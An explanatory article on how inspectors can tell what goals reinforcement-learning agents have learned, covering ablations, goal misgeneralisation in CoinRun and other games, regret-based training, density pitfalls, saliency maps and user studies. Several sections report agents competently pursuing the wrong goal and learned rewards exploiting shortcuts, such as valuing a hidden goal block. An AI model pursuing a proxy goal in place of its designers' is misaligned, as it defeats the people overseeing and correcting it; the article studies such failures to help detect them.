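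With a working copy of the agent, an inspector can find out what caused a particular action by changing one part of the agent at a time. If the action disappears when the weight on information is set to zero, curiosity was responsible, and if it disappears when the agent looks further ahead, its short horizon was responsible. Researchers already remove the information-seeking term to see how performance suffers, as in the 2021 mountain-car ablation, but an inspector should do this with learning switched off. An agent that kept learning without curiosity would collect different data and form different beliefs, so a change in its behaviour could come from those beliefs or from the missing curiosity.

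## Unfamiliar situations and observations that cannot be plotted

Switching off one part of an agent at a time explains what it did in the situations an inspector tried. Predicting what it will do in a new situation is harder, because a learned prior is reliable only where the agent has experience. Most agents also observe far more than two numbers, so nobody can plot their priors the way Noel and colleagues did.

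### Where the agent has never been

A contour plot of *U* covers every combination of position and velocity, but the agent trained on only some of them. For example, an episode that starts in the valley and ends at the flag can never contain a car moving left at full speed just below the flag. The network still returns a number for that situation, but the number depends on how the network extrapolates, and the plot doesn't distinguish it from numbers based on training experience.

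*GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward may give "arbitrary or misleading values" to states that training did not cover. An inspector can avoid being misled by marking the visited situations on the plot and ignoring the rest.

This precaution fails when a new situation looks familiar but differs in a way that matters. The network's output may then follow a consistent but wrong pattern, and the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

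### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

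During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" give every trajectory the same return. Reweighting base behaviour by either return therefore produces the same density:

$$\frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{R_{\text{coin}}(\tau)/T}}{Z_{\text{coin}}} = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{R_{\text{end}}(\tau)/T}}{Z_{\text{end}}}$$

The log ratios are the same too. Even with a perfect density of rewarding trajectories from the training levels and perfect knowledge of base behaviour, no one could tell which goal the agent had learned. Unlike rewards that differ only by potential shaping, the two CoinRun goals lead to different behaviour once someone moves the coin.

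Success rates can make this problem hard to see. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 59% is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent wanted the coin even some of the time. Its small advantage may come from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the agent, which had an *actor* that chose the actions and a *critic* that estimated the value of each situation. The critic is the closest counterpart to *U*. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Checking the critic this way would have shown that the agent did not value the coin.

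They might then have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, which was also wrong. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs that got that far. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Noel and colleagues' agent plans directly with *U* instead of using a separate actor, so this mismatch shouldn't arise there. But its planner depends on a learned model of the world, which also has to extrapolate.

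Agents can also come to treat an intermediate goal as a final one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chest.

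### Making the goals come apart

If the training data are ambiguous between two goals, no method of reading them can remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The obvious remedy is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough.

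A designer who doesn't know which goals the agent might confuse can't choose the variation so easily. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse.

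Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep selecting those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise within the range of levels searched.

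In their experiments, ordinary training needed informative levels to make up about 10% of the total in two environments and 1% in a third. The best regret-based method worked with every share they tried, down to 0.001%, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When the researchers instead estimated that return from the agent's own past results, the method did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. All the methods also depend on the reward being right in unusual levels. An inspector could use a similar search on a finished agent, since its goal is most likely to differ from the designer's in the levels with the most regret.

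Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history instead. They trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross, in one or two stages. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, including shapes and colours that no agent had trained on. For each agent, they used some of its choices to fit a single score per object. In 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

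Brown and Young's model values an object by adding the values of its colour and shape. Each stage of training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, and more noticeable features take a larger share of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 1 and shape takes four times the share that colour does. Training on a red cross gives 0.8 to "cross" and 0.2 to "red". If the second stage trains the agent to find a red ring, the ring starts with a value of 0.2 from "red". The remaining 0.8 is split in the same proportions, which adds 0.64 to "ring" and 0.16 to "red".

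| Object | After training on the red cross | After further training on the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1.16 |
| Red ring | 0.2 | 1 |
| Blue cross | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0.64 |

In this example, the agent would still prefer a red cross to a red ring, although its latest training rewarded only the ring. The real agents showed the same tendencies. Goals from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger, which left the new feature weaker. An inspector who knew only the latest reward would miss this. The exact order of training mattered less, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well.

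The weights on shape and colour may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single random seed for each agent, so their model would need refitting for a different system.

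If a policy is simple enough, a reader can spot a missing goal in it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions about the squares around it. The agent had to cross a room containing lava to reach a goal. The tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. As the tree suggested, the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Few agents have policies this short, and large neural networks don't.

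### Goals matched in learned features

Even if each of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 camera image could only be black or white, there would be about 10<sup>1233</sup> possible images, so a complete map of preferences over images is impossible. An agent can instead store one image of its goal and compare what it sees with that image, but it then needs a measure of similarity.

Comparing an observation with a goal image pixel by pixel works badly. *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that has to touch a target. Because the background fills most of the picture, an arm in a completely different position scored 0.98, while the goal itself scored 1.00. The agent that relied on this comparison failed in every run.

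Their alternative learns which features to compare. One network turns an observation *o* into a list of features, and another does the same for the agent's internal state *s*. Training raises the match between features that belong to the same moment and lowers it between features from different moments. After training, the match approximates a log ratio:

$$f(o, s) = h(o) \cdot g(s) \approx \log \frac{p(o \mid s)}{p(o)}$$

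The agent then looks for states that match the goal image well and other images badly. It learned the arm task quickly and succeeded even when videos played in the background, although its goal image showed the original plain blue background.

The inspector can still look at the goal image but can no longer tell from it which features count. The blue background turned out to be irrelevant, as the designers would have wanted, but only the experiment revealed this. In another task, the agent had to reach a green square in one corner of a grid, and its goal image showed it standing there. The learned measure gave high scores to all four corners, although the green one and its neighbours stood out most. A person looking at the image would probably guess that the green square mattered, not corners in general.

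Mazzaglia and colleagues also warn that an agent that has never seen the goal during training may stop at the most similar state it knows. An inspector would see the right goal image but an agent that stops in the wrong place. To explain this, the inspector would need to know which states the agent had visited and how the agent uses its features to measure similarity.

### Peaks that depend on the coordinates

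Even a density that someone can plot may be misleading, because its peaks depend on how one measures the observations. Suppose a learned prior covers a quantity *x* between 0 and 1, with density 2*x*. The density is highest at 1, so the agent appears to favour values near 1. Now suppose that someone records *y* = *x*² instead, as they might record a car's kinetic energy instead of its speed. The density changes according to the rule

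$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left| dy/dx \right|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1$$

The two densities describe the same prior, although the new one is flat and seems to show no preference. The probability that *x* is above 0.9 is 0.19, and so is the probability that *y* is above 0.81. The peak disappeared because squaring stretches the scale near 1 and squeezes it near 0, so the same probability is spread over different lengths.

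Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that for almost any ranking of the points, there are coordinates in which the density follows that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while the distribution as a whole keeps exactly the same shape. Their paper is about detecting unusual data, but the result applies equally to using a density to find an agent's favourite outcome.

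The outputs of *U* do not have this problem, because each one scores a situation, and the score is the same whether someone records speed or energy. Converting *U* into a density introduces the problem, because integrating over velocity gives a different prior from integrating over energy. This is another reason to treat *U* as a value function.

Changing coordinates also leaves ratios of densities unchanged. Suppose base behaviour is uniform in *x*, with a density of 1, so the ratio of the prior to base behaviour is 2*x*. In the new coordinate, the prior has a density of 1 and base behaviour has a density of 1/(2*x*), so the ratio is still 2*x*. The change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. An inspector who takes the log ratio of a learned density to base behaviour therefore gets the same answer in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios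 more promising than single densities, but note that someone has to choose what to compare with.

### The most probable point and the typical sample

Someone who can't plot a density might use a program to find its highest point and take that as the agent's ideal outcome. When the density has many dimensions, this point may look unlike anything the agent would produce.

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 moves and gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The most probable single sequence contains no mistakes, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs. A typical sequence contains about ten mistakes. Each such sequence is less probable than the perfect one, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. An inspector who looked only at the perfect sequence would expect the agent to make no mistakes.

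The same thing happens with continuous quantities. If 10,000 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. But a sample nearly always lies about 100 away from that point, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. Under a prior over images with this kind of variation, the most probable image would be perfectly smooth, but typical images would be grainy.

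Le Lan and Dinh describe a common response: looking for points whose log density is close to the average instead of the highest. This works for the bell curves, but the average log density also depends on the coordinates. Drawing samples avoids both problems, because changing the coordinates changes only how a sample is described, not how often it turns up.

### Samples, heat maps and invented inputs

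Sampled trajectories are probably the best substitute for a plot when an agent or planner can generate whole trajectories. Their main weakness is that they seldom show rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one trajectory out of a thousand, a person who watches 20 has a 98% chance of missing it. Samples from the training environment also can't distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour there. For example, every successful run of the CoinRun agent in its training levels ends at the coin, whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

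A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, usually by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. An *occlusion map* finds these parts by blurring one region at a time. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied both to networks that had learned to predict rewards.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The true reward rule compares the images from before and after each move, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This shortcut works in training because the agent hides the block when it reaches it.

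A saliency map could only suggest the shortcut, so they confirmed it with counterfactual inputs, which were images they made by hand that would not normally occur. When they removed the goal block, the network's output was close to 1. When they added a second block, the output stayed near 0 even as the agent reached the first, and with many blocks it became strongly negative.

An agent's behaviour under this faulty reward was still hard to predict. In a grid with two goal blocks, the outputs were wrong everywhere, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a block still scored slightly better than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, since the agent would have an incentive to go there. A reader cannot use either kind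 of map to tell a harmless error from a disastrous one, because the maps show what changes the output, not how behaviour would change as a result.

The maps can also be ambiguous. In CoinRun, they highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the wall seemed more important, but that the coin might matter too. They also found it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the value. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) reports a more direct failure in the video game Amidar. Changing the displayed score made an agent play worse by differing amounts, but the saliency maps remained similar.

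Invented inputs give clearer evidence, but only about possibilities that someone has thought to test. A person who never suspected that the coin was irrelevant would have no reason to remove it from the picture. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends the idea from single inputs to whole trajectories, and its method works with any kind of reward function. It notes that the alternative, building the reward function in a readable form such as a decision tree, can make it perform worse.

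### Whether people can name the goal

In most of these studies, the researchers themselves judge whether an explanation is helpful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing what people can do with an explanation instead of asking whether they like it. One option is to have people predict the agent's next action, but that action may be easy to guess and reveals little about the agent's long-term goal. Another is to have them choose the agent's goal from a list.

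Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the second kind of test with 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

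| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent at a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | A picture of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

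The video, a kind of sample, worked best, but only 11 people named all four goals correctly with it. The saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants were also overconfident, and with the next-action explanation, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

The result for expected rewards matters most for learned priors, because this explanation comes closest to showing people an agent's value function. About half the participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, their answers were close to guesses. People apparently need to know what earns the reward, which a chart of expected rewards doesn't show.

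An inspector would have a harder task than these participants because they would have no list containing the right answer. The test also treats the training reward as the agent's true goal, so with the CoinRun agent it would count "get the coin" as correct and "move right" as a mistake. A fairer test would be to show people the explanation, move the coin and ask them where the agent will go.
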